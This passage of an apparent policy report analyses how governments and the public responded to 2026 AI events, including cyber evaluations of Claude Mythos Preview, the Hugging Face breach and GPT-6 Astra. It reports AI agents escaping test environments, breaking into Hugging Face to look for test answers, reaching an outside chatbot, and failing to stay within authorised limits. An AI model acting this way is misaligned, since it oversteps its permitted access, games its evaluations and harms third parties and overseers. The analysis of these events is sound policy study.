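The Bank of Canada discussed the model with the country's main lenders on 10 April, and the Bank of England was planning a similar meeting. Central banks already supervise how lenders handle cyberattacks, so they had a procedure for such warnings.

Britain could also check some of Anthropic's claims. The AI Security Institute, which Sunak's government founded in 2023 under another name, had been making harder and harder cyber tests for three years. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes the model as a step up at a time when AI was already improving rapidly at cyber tasks. On the institute's hardest set of single tasks, which no model could do before April 2025, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time.

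The institute also ran a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete every step, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Anthropic's earlier Claude Opus 4.6. It couldn't finish a second simulation, called Cooling Tower. The simulated networks had no defenders or alarms, so the institute couldn't say whether the model would succeed against a well-protected system. The institute advised organisations to follow standard security practice by installing updates, controlling access and keeping good records.

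### Three answers to whether it was a jump

In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), Epoch AI applied the method behind its general index to about fifteen cyber tests, most of which measure how well a model builds exploits. It found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025. In May, an analyst had put the model less than a month ahead on cyber tests (*How good is Mythos?*). Anthropic's own index suggested a large lead in general ability.

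| Estimate | What it measures | Mythos Preview, months ahead | GPT-5.5, months ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, June | Mostly building exploits | 7 (90% interval 3 to 13) | 3 (1 to 5) |
| *How good is Mythos?*, May | Several kinds of cyber test | 0.75 (90th percentile 2.6) | 1.36 (4.8) |
| *How good is Mythos?*, May | General ability, on Epoch's index | 1 to 2 | No estimate |
| Anthropic's index, as the May analyst reads it | General ability, compared with Anthropic's earlier models | 5 to 7 | No estimate |

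The first reason for the disagreement is that testers had two different versions of the model. Some evaluated an early checkpoint, saved before training was complete, while the partners in Project Glasswing received a much stronger version in April. Epoch found that the early version was very close to GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released later that month. The British institute first reported that Mythos Preview couldn't finish Cooling Tower. When it tested the April version, the model finished in 3 of 10 attempts, and no other model had finished once.

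The estimates also differed because they relied on different tests. The May analyst's strongest evidence against a big jump was CyberGym, in which a model has to crash a program using a known flaw. Mythos Preview scored 83.1% and GPT-5.5 scored 81.8%, both about on trend. Epoch thinks CyberGym is essentially saturated. About 5% of its problems have descriptions too vague to solve, and the instructions don't clearly forbid crashing the program through a different flaw, so models may lose marks for doing that. A saturated test can hardly separate two strong models. Harder tests that came out later, such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym, showed a large gap between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. According to figures Anthropic published in June, Mythos Preview completed 29.2% of the attacks in a test by the security company Irregular, while Claude Opus 4.8, a newer Anthropic model than Opus 4.6, completed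 16.6%.

The analyst's cyber estimate was reasonable for the evidence available in May, but most of that evidence concerned the weaker version and the easier tests. Epoch's figure is the better estimate for exploit building. Its interval is wide, but even the lower end would put the model three months ahead of trend.

The third reason, which explains the gap on general ability, is that the two trend lines are based on different sets of earlier models. Anthropic's line uses only its own models, while Epoch's uses the best models from any company. Suppose the best scores in the industry rise by 15 points a year and one company's models usually score 5 points lower, which puts them four months behind. If the company's next model lands on the industry's line, it is four months ahead of the company's own trend but not ahead of the industry's.

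The May analyst tested this by converting Anthropic's score for Mythos Preview to Epoch's scale. This kept Anthropic's choice of tests but changed the comparison, and the lead fell to 1.6 months. Two other estimates, based on published test results, put the model at about 160.4 and 161.5 on Epoch's index. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, which came out the same month, scored 161.7. Mythos Preview was therefore roughly level with its best rival in general ability.

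Anthropic acknowledged further problems with its estimate in the system card. The company fitted two straight lines to its models' scores and found that the second was between 1.86 and 4.3 times as steep as the first, depending on where it put the bend. A later bend fits the same rise into less time, which makes the second line steeper. Few tests were hard enough to measure the model precisely, so the margins of error were large. Anthropic credited the gains to human research rather than help from AI, but said it couldn't publish the details that would show this.

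Mythos Preview's measured lead also depends on the date used. The analyst dated every other model from its general release, but dated Mythos Preview from its announcement because it never had a general release. If buyers had got the same model in June, its lead would have been two months shorter, which would have erased its general lead and cut its lead in building exploits from seven months to five.

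### Finding flaws

Mythos Preview's ability to find flaws drew most of the headlines, but the evidence of a jump in that ability is weaker. Epoch AI counted the serious flaws that 21 large organisations recorded publicly. The count was about 2.4 times the 2025 average in April and about 3.6 times in May. This rise coincided with the model's release, but also with up to $100 million in free use of it, so the count could have risen because of more searching, even if the model was no better at finding flaws than earlier ones.

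Earlier models could already do much of this work. AISLE, a security start-up that sells its own product, reported that even small, freely downloadable models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had already checked their code with other AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl and flagged four more that weren't real. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found problems "to any particular higher or more advanced degree" than earlier tools.

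Curl is one of the most heavily checked programs in the world, so it may be a poor guide to ordinary software. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, rated the model as good as elite human researchers, although the model found no new types of flaw. The clearest gain may have been in sorting real flaws from false alarms, even if the model didn't find many more flaws for the same money. By building a working exploit, the model can show that a flaw is real, so the people who have to fix it waste less time.

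### Capability or publicity

On one reading, officials reacted to a real jump in a dangerous skill. Epoch's estimate supports this, and so does the spread of alarm well beyond people who favor regulation. Leicht and Phillips-Robins note that even Sacks called the cyber risks "more on the real side". Attackers with this skill could do serious damage before companies could repair their software, so officials had good reason to act even though the model's general ability was close to trend.

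The other reading is that AI had been getting steadily better at hacking for years, and Anthropic's announcement made officials notice. The dates support this reading. Bessent and Powell met the banks on the day of the announcement, when the main evidence was Anthropic's own account and its partners' experience. Epoch's estimate of the size of the jump came nine weeks later. Officials also weren't responding in April to measured scores passing a limit, because the government hadn't set one.

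GPT-5.5 is a partial test of whether the announcement of Mythos Preview, and not only its capability, drew the government's attention. In tests by OpenAI and the British institute, GPT-5.5 was almost as good as Mythos Preview at cyber tasks, but OpenAI didn't announce that it was too dangerous to sell. Kahn reports that the government scrutinized OpenAI's plans to widen access to it much less. The comparison is imperfect because officials were already working on the problem when GPT-5.5 came out, and Epoch later found the April version of Mythos Preview clearly better. In June, officials also applied their restrictions to OpenAI's next model, so their concern had by then spread beyond Anthropic.

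Both readings are partly right. The jump in the model's ability to build exploits explains why the concern lasted once outsiders had tested it. Anthropic's decision to publicise the model and refuse to sell it explains why the concern began on 7 April. The company had been using an early version since February, and the voluntary testing agreements did not require it to tell the public. If it had quietly sold the model with a few safeguards, officials might have treated it as another update.

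This makes the trigger depend on what developers choose to disclose. Leicht and Phillips-Robins call the danger "governance by streetlight", in which the government acts on what it happens to see and companies that hide a capability escape attention. The June ban made this worse because Anthropic had warned officials about its model and then lost access to its market for more than two weeks. The next company to discover a dangerous ability in its model therefore has a reason to say less about it.

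## The Hugging Face breach and GPT-6 Astra, summer 2026: an accident compared with launches

Officials worried about Mythos Preview because of what an attacker might do with it. Three months later, in July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for developers, with no attacker directing them. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack when some of them got out of their test environment and went looking for the test answers in Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), when it didn't yet know whose agents were responsible. Five days later OpenAI (2026) said they were its own and called the breach "an unprecedented cyber incident".

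The breach comes closer than any launch to the events Birkland studied, because it was sudden and had a named victim. But it did little harm, which makes it more like Three Mile Island than an oil spill. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face found the agents had reached only five customer datasets. If accidents move governments more than launches do, we would expect officials to have responded faster or more firmly to the breach than to Mythos Preview.

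### What companies and governments did

| Date in 2026 | Companies | Governments |
|---|---|---|
| 16–21 July | Hugging Face announces the breach; OpenAI takes responsibility and halts its riskiest research runs | |
| 29–30 July | More than 1,200 AI company employees back "Pacing the Frontier" | Trump floats further controls |
| 7 August | OpenAI slows work on its next model, Astra | Officials are already briefing companies on a process for testing models before release |
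| 18–28 August | OpenAI discloses a two-week training pause, publishes its report on the breach and restarts its largest run | |
| 3 September | OpenAI begins releasing GPT-6 Astra | |
| 10–11 September | | Senators of both parties question OpenAI |
| 20–25 September | Another agent gets out during training; OpenAI pauses more work | |
| 29 September | Six companies sign the White House Accord | Trump signs the Accord |
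| 30 September | Google withholds Gemini 4 Argon from the public | An official confirms a Federal Trade Commission inquiry |
| 16 November | | California sues OpenAI |
| 3 December | The companies accept dates for carrying out the Accord | |

OpenAI acted first, without a government order. It said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped one kind of training for two weeks on the models it meant to release next, and was still holding back its largest planned run. It also began monitoring more of its research, and estimated that the monitoring would use about a fifth as much computing power as the work being monitored. No major developer had announced a pause after the 2023 letter, but OpenAI stopped some of its training after its own agents broke into another company.

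Despite the new precautions, on 20 September an agent in a training run got out of its test environment and reached an outside chatbot. California alleges in its complaint, according to IBTimes UK, that OpenAI noticed within minutes but the run went on for another two hours. OpenAI then said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India.

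Employees responded almost as quickly as their employers. Euronews' *The people building AI are asking governments to 'decelerate' the industry* (2026) reported on 29 July that staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", after the breach. It called for "technical and governance tools" that would allow more time to deal with new risks. Semafor reported that Anthropic's chief executive and senior figures at OpenAI and Google DeepMind also signed. The organisers may have begun drafting the petition before the breach, since eight days is a short time to agree a text and collect more than 1,200 names.

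Semafor also reported that the breach and the calls for a pause had led Trump to float further controls on AI development. He didn't follow through. By mid-September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) was describing him as still opposed to regulation.

Republican senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions on 10 September and gave it three weeks to answer. Stanciuc (2026), in *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*, reports that he called it reckless of OpenAI to keep testing after it detected the behaviour. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) reported the next day that other senators had also sent queries.

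Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, the Democrat who had chaired the 2023 hearing with Altman, then pressed Senate leaders for a vote on their AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). But the midterm elections were seven weeks away, and Everett and Gold, in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (2026), judged the chance to act before them "essentially shut". On 29 September, the day of the Accord, they reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026) that senators might not even manage to introduce a joint bill before the election.

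Axios reported that the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, had begun investigating the main AI developers before OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach. An official confirmed the investigation to Reuters on 30 September, so it is easy to mistake for a reaction to the accident.

### The Accord

The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed the White House Accord with Trump on 29 September. They promised internal controls to track what their models can do, teams to run those controls, outside auditors, and an independent committee to oversee the teams. The Accord is voluntary. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) notes that Trump called it morally binding and praised self-regulation. The vice president said the same day that the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House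 unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

Trump also signed an executive order, but it mainly made federal agencies write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), a law firm's guide for companies, points out that the order puts no duties on private parties. The firm thinks the Accord could eventually matter more, because voluntary promises can shape what later counts as reasonable conduct, even for companies that never signed.

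In December the signatories agreed to hire auditors by 31 December 2026 and adopt minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The White House said the controls should ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". That closely describes the Hugging Face breach, and the June order's scheme for testing models before release did not address such behaviour. The White House's wording is the best evidence that the accident affected what the government asked for.

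### Astra, GPT-6.1 and Gemini 4 Argon

OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra as more dangerous than anything it had released before. The company's safety policy has a "critical" level for hacking ability, which a model reaches if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company couldn't rule out that Astra was at this level. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that it was, the first time the company had given a model that rating.

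OpenAI began the release two days later. At first it limited the most advanced hacking functions to a small group of testers, and it trained the model to refuse harmful requests from everyone else. The company also used the accident to argue that people could trust the new model. It built a test from the hardest tasks in the evaluation that had led to the breach, and checked whether models would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models behind the breach, tried to do so in 56% of trials with its safeguards off, and Astra never did. Outsiders couldn't check these figures. On 28 September the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had shelved its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because it didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

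Two days after that report, Google said it would release Gemini 4 Argon, its most powerful model, only to a restricted group for now (AFP, *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*, 2026).

None of the three announcements seems to have prompted a separate official act. When OpenAI slowed work on Astra in August, a White House official said only that the company had "voluntarily informed the administration", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). That week, officials were briefing selected companies on how the government would evaluate models before release. They hadn't settled how long a review would take, who would see the models or how dangerous a model had to be to qualify. Astra therefore became a case for a process officials had been building since June.

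In Congress, Astra became another argument for a bill about accidents. An August article on the website of Rep. Lieu's office moves from the Astra news to the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require companies to be able to shut their systems down. The article presents the Act as a response to recent security incidents. Astra had no part in the breach, as OpenAI said more than once, but by then the two were being discussed together.

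In June, officials had cut off access to Claude Fable 5 within days, but they left the release of Astra to OpenAI. One explanation is that OpenAI told them early and limited access itself, so they had less to add. Another is that the June ban had gone badly and they didn't want to repeat it. Novelty probably mattered as well. In April, bank chiefs were summoned to the Treasury over a withheld model, but by the end of September people were used to models being withheld at launch.

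### Speed, institutions and legal force

| | Mythos Preview and Fable 5 | Hugging Face breach | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| First known response by senior officials | The day of the announcement | Nine days after OpenAI took responsibility | A comment that OpenAI had told them |
| Who acted | Treasury, central bank, White House, export-control officials | The president, senators, a state attorney general | Mainly OpenAI |
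| Binding federal measure | A ban on access, lifted within three weeks | None by early December | None |

The April launch clearly drew policy attention faster than the accident did, but the comparison isn't quite fair. Anthropic had briefed officials before its public announcement, whereas Hugging Face reported a break-in by an unknown party. Hawley's questions came 51 days after OpenAI took responsibility and 15 days after it published its technical report, and much of the longer period fell in August, when Congress is usually in recess. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed several signs of models escaping their test environments. Senators may have been responding to evidence of fault as much as to the break-in.

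That would also explain which institutions got involved, because an accident gives investigators someone to question and sue. After Mythos Preview, the officials who acted were mostly those who protect banks or control who may buy a technology. After the breach, the most forceful steps came from senators, who asked questions, and from California's attorney general.

California's lawsuit is the only response to the breach that could lead to a compulsory order. It accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and violating the state's unfair competition law, and claims the hack was "entirely foreseeable" (Grande, 2026, *Calif. Sues OpenAI Over AI Agents' Attacks During Testing*). No court has tested the allegations. The state wants $2,500 from each of two defendants for every proven violation. If a court counted each of the roughly 80 alleged incidents as one violation, the total would be about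 $400,000. That is a trivial sum for OpenAI, so an injunction governing how it runs its tests would matter far more.

No federal rule fitted the accident, and the policy stream had little ready to address it. The process officials had prepared since Mythos Preview covered models that companies were about to sell. The more capable of the models behind the breach was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so it would never have undergone a pre-release test. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Institute, said the day after OpenAI's admission, in a reaction collected by Common Dreams: "We cannot rely solely on testing models just before commercial release."

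The Commerce Department acted quickly after a scandal that autumn. On 29 October *The New York Times* reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had a close relationship with a woman whom US officials considered a Chinese intelligence asset. She had worked for a Singapore company already accused of helping restricted chips reach China. Within 18 days the department issued an interim rule on Chinese developers renting such chips abroad, and a week later it put the Singapore company on its trade blacklist, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. The department may have been preparing the rule anyway. It also already had the power to control chip exports, but no comparable power over how a company tests a model.

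### Separating the accident from the launches

Much of what looks like a response to the breach had begun before it. On 18 July, three days before OpenAI took responsibility, *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a CNBC report that companies needed government approval for the lists of partners who could use their restricted models. The White House called participation voluntary. In June, Representative Jay Obernolte had introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would require incident reports and independent audits, and would let the commerce secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent risk of catastrophe. Fourteen months earlier, he had concluded from DeepSeek that America needed light-touch rules. The accident did not change his mind, since he introduced the bill before it happened.

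The breach changed what lawmakers proposed. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists bills that would make companies liable when their agents hack someone, and a framework from Senator Maria Cantwell that would require developers to report losing control of an agent. Ted Lieu, who introduced the resolution written by ChatGPT in 2023, now had his kill-switch bill, and Josh Gottheimer, who had proposed the DeepSeek ban, had a Stop Rogue AI Act. The same few legislators keep proposing a new bill after each event, much as Kingdon's policy entrepreneurs would. These proposals concern what agents do inside and outside a company's tests, which the debate over Mythos Preview had largely left out.

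People also disagreed about the lesson. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objected to the word "rogue", arguing that the models had pursued the task they were given under a badly designed reward. Hugging Face used the breach to argue for openness. The leading commercial models had refused to help it analyse the attack because their safeguards couldn't tell a defender from an attacker, so the company had to use a freely downloadable Chinese model. Officials could cite the breach in favour of tighter control or wider access, as they had cited DeepSeek on both sides of the debate over chip exports.

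Some of the pressure on the next Congress has other sources. Democrats won both chambers in November, and in one exit poll 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. That figure combines fear of AI with anger about electricity and land. A test by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, found that four popular chatbots could be led to help plan terrorist attacks, and Senator Maggie Hassan responded by planning hearings (Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings* (2026)). The breach has more directly influenced a new House caucus on AI safety, whose members intend to assess the causes of AI malfunctions and advise Congress on how to respond.

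By 4 December lawmakers still had not agreed on a bill, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Representative Lori Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act to require more incident reports, and Lau and colleagues say she may go ahead without Obernolte, its Republican author. A stronger bill could then lose the support of Republicans, who hold the White House.

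Governments still rely on what companies tell them about accidents. California alleges that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 cases in which it lost control of its agents during testing, but had made only 27 of them public. If that is true, the public never heard about most of the accidents that might have prompted a response.

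## Whether attention and public concern rise in steps

Accounts of single launches can't settle whether attention rises in steps, because anyone who starts from a launch will find something that happened after it. Measures that span several launches are a better test, but there are few of them and they don't all show the same pattern.

Attention, concern and beliefs about progress are three different things. Attention is how much time and space people give to AI, and both are limited for a news editor or a senator. Concern is how worried people tell pollsters they are. Beliefs about progress are what people think AI can do and how fast they think it is improving. A voter who has worried about AI since 2023 may rarely think about it and may not know that the models have changed.

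### Attention

Attention on social media jumps and falls back. Tweets about ChatGPT dropped within weeks of the launch and picked up again in January 2023. The spike in Bluesky posts about DeepSeek in January 2025 ended almost as quickly. News coverage of AI rose about sixfold after November 2022, but the study behind that figure ends six months later, so it can't show whether the increase lasted.

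Search interest is hard to interpret. Google Trends, the usual source, gives each week's searches as a percentage of the busiest week in the chosen period. A higher peak later on lowers the figures for all earlier weeks, so the same launch can look huge in a chart that ends in 2023 and small in one that ends in 2026. Many people also search for "ChatGPT" to reach the website, so a rising line may only mean that they use it every day.

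Public attention matters for policy if officials follow it. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, found that Congress does follow it, using 4.9 million tweets about AI by members of the public and 1,477 by members of Congress from 2017 to 2019. Schiff warns that the finding is weak evidence of causation, and cites a study of 100 policy topics in which Congress did not follow the general public. His data end before any of the launches that moved policy.

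Legislatures kept much more of their new interest than social media users did. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025), from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), searches the minutes of legislatures in 75 countries and territories for the phrase "artificial intelligence" and counts each session that mentions it once. It found 1,557 such sessions in 2023 and 1,889 in 2024. The 2024 total was more than nine times the 2016 total, an average increase of about 32% a year, so the 21% rise in 2024 was slower than average. Once AI comes up in every session, the count can't rise, even if members discuss it more.

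The American figures are more revealing. The table combines figures from that report and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). A dash marks a year for which neither report gives a figure.

| United States | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Witnesses at congressional hearings on AI | 18 | 131 | – | 102 |
| AI bills proposed in Congress | – | 171 | 221 | – |
| Federal regulations that mention AI | – | 25 | 59 | 58 |
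| State laws on AI | – | 49 | 131 | 150 |

Seven times as many witnesses testified at congressional hearings on AI in 2023 as in 2022, and in 2025 the number was still more than five times the 2022 level. Stanford HAI calls the timing of this step consistent with the arrival of generative AI in late 2022. The number of AI regulations and state laws, which take longer to draft and agree on, jumped in 2024, though Congress passed only four AI laws that year. Biden's executive order of October 2023 told many agencies to act, so it probably accounts for some of the rise in regulations.

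The number of regulations hardly changed between 2024 and 2025, but the 2025 total includes Trump's orders to remove restrictions on AI developers and to challenge state AI laws. Officials kept paying attention to AI while their aims reversed, and a count of regulations doesn't show that change.

### Concern

Pollsters often change their questions, and small changes in wording can shift results by several points, so only questions repeated word for word can show a trend. Our World in Data, a research site, notes that long-run, comparable opinion data on AI are rare.

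The best such series tracks whether Americans feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both about the growing use of AI in daily life. Pew Research Center (2026) reports that 38% were more concerned than excited in December 2022 and 52% in the summer of 2023. The next three surveys, the last in June 2026, found 51%, 50% and 52%. The margin of error in June 2026 was 1.8 points, so the later readings are statistically indistinguishable, while the rise in 2023 is far too large to be chance.

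Pew ran the December survey from 12 to 18 December 2022, about two weeks after ChatGPT came out. Concern was almost the same as in November 2021, when 37% were more concerned than excited, though Pew had worded the question a little differently. ChatGPT's launch therefore didn't alarm the public at once, although many Americans hadn't tried it yet. By the next survey, GPT-4 had come out, researchers had called for a pause, and the heads of the leading companies had signed a statement about the risk of extinction from AI. The poll can't separate the effects of these events, but the delay suggests that people became worried as they heard more about AI.

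The overall share has been flat since 2023, but age groups have moved in opposite directions. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that the share who were more concerned than excited rose from 42% in 2023 to 55% in 2026 among adults under 30, and fell from 59% to 47% among those aged 50 to 64. Annual surveys can also miss a burst of worry that rises and fades between them. Pew's surveys came five months after the DeepSeek crash and more than two months after the announcement of Claude Mythos Preview.

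Two other pollsters found that concern fell and then rose again. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who believed AI does more harm than good was 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. YouGov has asked Americans several times how concerned they are that AI will "cause the end of the human race on Earth". In April 2023, a few weeks after the pause letter, 46% were very or somewhat concerned. YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023) puts the share at 43% that November. It had fallen to 36% by the end of 2024, according to the trade site MarketingProfs, and YouGov (2025) found 37% in March 2025 and 43% in June.

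| Question, repeated in the same words | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |
| AI does more harm than good | 40% | – | 31% | 39% |
| Concerned that AI will end the human race | 46%, then 43% | 36% | 37%, then 43% | – |
| Workers worried that AI will cost them their job or hours | 35% | 35%, then 34% | 35% | – |

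The last row, also from YouGov, didn't change. The rise in fear of extinction between March and June 2025 is only just large enough to take seriously. YouGov gives a margin of error of about 4 points for its June sample, so if the March sample had a similar margin, the margin on the change is nearer 6. But the share of Americans who expected AI to be bad for society also rose, from 34% in December 2024 to 40% in March, 41% in April and 47% in June. No single launch explains a six-month climb. DeepSeek-R1 came out near the start of it, but the 6-point rise between April and June, as large as the one between December and March, came after the excitement had died down.

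YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase in the number who see artificial* (2023) reports that the share of Britons who named AI among the most likely causes of human extinction was 5% in 2016, 7% in February 2022 and 17% about fifteen months later. AI was the only cause that more people chose than before. YouGov published this just after the extinction statement, so the 17% may have been a temporary high.

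In the same poll, the share who wanted the government to prepare plans for threats from AI and robots had been rising since long before ChatGPT. It rose by 17 points between 2016 and 2022, then by another 20 to reach 64%, so the warnings can't have caused all of the increase.

The most recent rise is in worry about jobs. Pew Research Center found that 64% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in 2024 and 71% in June 2026. Gallup's figure rose from 73% to 79% between 2025 and 2026. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that 21% of employed Americans were concerned in April 2025 that AI might make their own job obsolete, and 30% in March 2026. The three pollsters used different methods, and all found an increase. But each has only one or two readings a year, so none can link the rise to a launch.

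The newest polls look dramatic, but most are single readings. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported on 30 September 2026 that 73% of Americans were concerned about a potential threat to human survival. YouGov's figure the year before was 43%, but the questions differ, so the 30-point gap does not measure a rise in concern. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a fast rise that month and a party divide, with 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans calling the risks of AI very serious. The Hugging Face breach and the calls to slow down came between Pew's poll and this YouGov poll, so Pew's next reading will be a good test of whether an accident can change its flat trend.

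Voters can also worry about AI without making it a priority. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters taken around the start of June 2026. Of these voters, 27% thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6% of the sample put AI among their two most important issues. Politicians who follow what voters rank highest would have seen little reason to act.

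### Beliefs about how fast AI is advancing

Beliefs about what AI can do have moved slowly. Gallup found that the share of Americans who said AI performs worse than people fell between 2023 and 2026 by seven percentage points for driving a car, six for giving financial advice and five for giving medical advice. Most of those who changed their minds now think AI is about as good as a person. On every task Gallup asked about in both years, respondents who rated AI worse than people still outnumbered those who rated it better. Over roughly the same period, the record score on Epoch's index rose by about 36 points, more than twice what the fast-improving models of 2025 gained in a year.

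Responses to a more general question changed more. YouGov (2026) reports that the number of Americans who rate computers as smarter than humans has doubled since 2022. With data from only the start and end of the period, the increase could have been a step in 2023 or a steady drift.

Few pollsters ask directly about speed. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in March 2026 that a slight majority thought AI was developing faster than they had expected, so their earlier picture was out of date. Pollsters more often ask whether AI is moving too fast. In May, 71% said it was in an Economist/YouGov poll, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). Bull's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reports 64% in an October poll by AP-NORC, a research centre linked to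 the Associated Press. Because different organisations ran the two polls, the lower October figure doesn't show that people became less concerned over the summer. The answers also depend partly on what people want, since someone who thinks AI has barely improved may still want it to slow down.

### Why steady progress can produce sudden reactions

In *The Politics of Attention* (2005), Bryan Jones and Frank Baumgartner argued that governments respond disproportionately to information, ignoring most of it for long periods and then reacting strongly. Because the agenda is short, officials deal with a new problem only when it displaces another.

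Changing a policy is also difficult, because a minister has to admit that the old one was wrong, find money, and persuade colleagues who liked things as they were. Doing nothing about a small error is therefore often sensible. But the errors add up while officials ignore them, and when the subject gets their attention they have to correct everything at once. Jones and Baumgartner compare this to an earthquake, in which friction holds a fault still while pressure steadily builds.

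Their main evidence came from American federal spending. If governments adjusted smoothly to events, yearly changes in each part of the budget would follow a bell curve. They found far more tiny and enormous changes than a bell curve would produce, and fewer moderate ones.

Suppose AI progresses by 15 points a year on some index, and officials revise their view only when it is 10 points out of date. They would then revise it every eight months. If AI progressed by 30 points a year, they would revise it every four months. Progress is smooth in both cases, and faster progress makes the revisions more frequent but not larger.

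Suppose, in the same invented example, that companies release a model every two months and each adds 2.5 points. Officials ignore the first three releases, react to the fourth, and ignore the fifth, although all five are equal advances. An analyst who compared each launch with the response to it would conclude that officials behave at random.

Officials make a larger correction when they have neglected an issue. If a war keeps them busy for a year after their last revision, they return to a gap of 15 points and have to close it all at once. The reaction to ChatGPT looks like an example, since most governments had ignored language models for the two years before its release.

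### How well the model fits

The model can be run on the record scores in Epoch's index. If officials start from GPT-4's 126.2 and react whenever a new record is at least 15 points above the score that last drew a reaction, they would have reacted in December 2024, when OpenAI released o1, and in March 2026, when it released GPT-5.4 Pro. Washington's actual bursts of activity came about a month after each of these dates, in January 2025 after DeepSeek-R1 and in April 2026 after Claude Mythos Preview.

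The match is less impressive than it looks, because an analyst can choose the threshold of 15 after seeing when the bursts happened. A threshold of 12 would put bursts in December 2024 and December 2025, and a threshold of 10 would put them in September 2024, April 2025 and March 2026. Nobody has measured how far out of date officials let their views become, and two bursts are too few to estimate it.

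The model also omits how visible a launch is. The clearest jump on the index came with OpenAI's reasoning models in the autumn of 2024, but officials did little until a free Chinese app introduced the public to the same kind of model. The model could be revised to say that a gap builds up out of public view until a visible launch reveals it. This version fits the cases better but is harder to refute, because an analyst can always explain a missing reaction by saying the launch wasn't visible enough.

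Public concern fits the pattern of rising in steps worst. Between Pew's 2023 and 2026 surveys, the index rose enough for three 10-point revisions, but Pew's overall figure for concern stayed within two points. The survey question may be part of the reason, because someone who was already "more concerned than excited" in 2023 had no stronger answer to give in 2026. That can't explain the Gallup and YouGov results, where concern fell while the models improved. If people's concern only ever catches up with the models' progress, it should never fall.

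### The issue-attention cycle

In his 1972 essay "Up and Down with Ecology", the economist Anthony Downs argued that public interest in a problem tends to rise and then fall, in five stages. At first only experts and interest groups are alarmed. Then some event alerts the public, who are alarmed but confident that society can solve the problem. People gradually learn what a solution would cost, and that some of them benefit from the arrangements that cause the problem. Interest declines as they grow discouraged or bored, and another issue takes over. In the last stage the problem gets only occasional bursts of attention, but the agencies and programmes that governments created at the height of interest remain.

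Downs thought problems were likely to follow this path if most people didn't suffer from them, if the causes also brought benefits, and if the subject stopped being exciting. AI met the first two conditions for most of this period. Pew Research Center (2026) found that about half of American adults now use chatbots, up from a third in 2024, although it worded the earlier question differently. Users who depend on a product could lose out under strict rules.

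Legislators also seem to have run into the difficulties of regulating AI. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, surveyed 129 American state legislators and studied AI laws passed between 2019 and 2022. Members of both parties cooperated easily while the measures were mild, but their agreement weakened as lobbyists became better organised and the proposed rules grew stronger.

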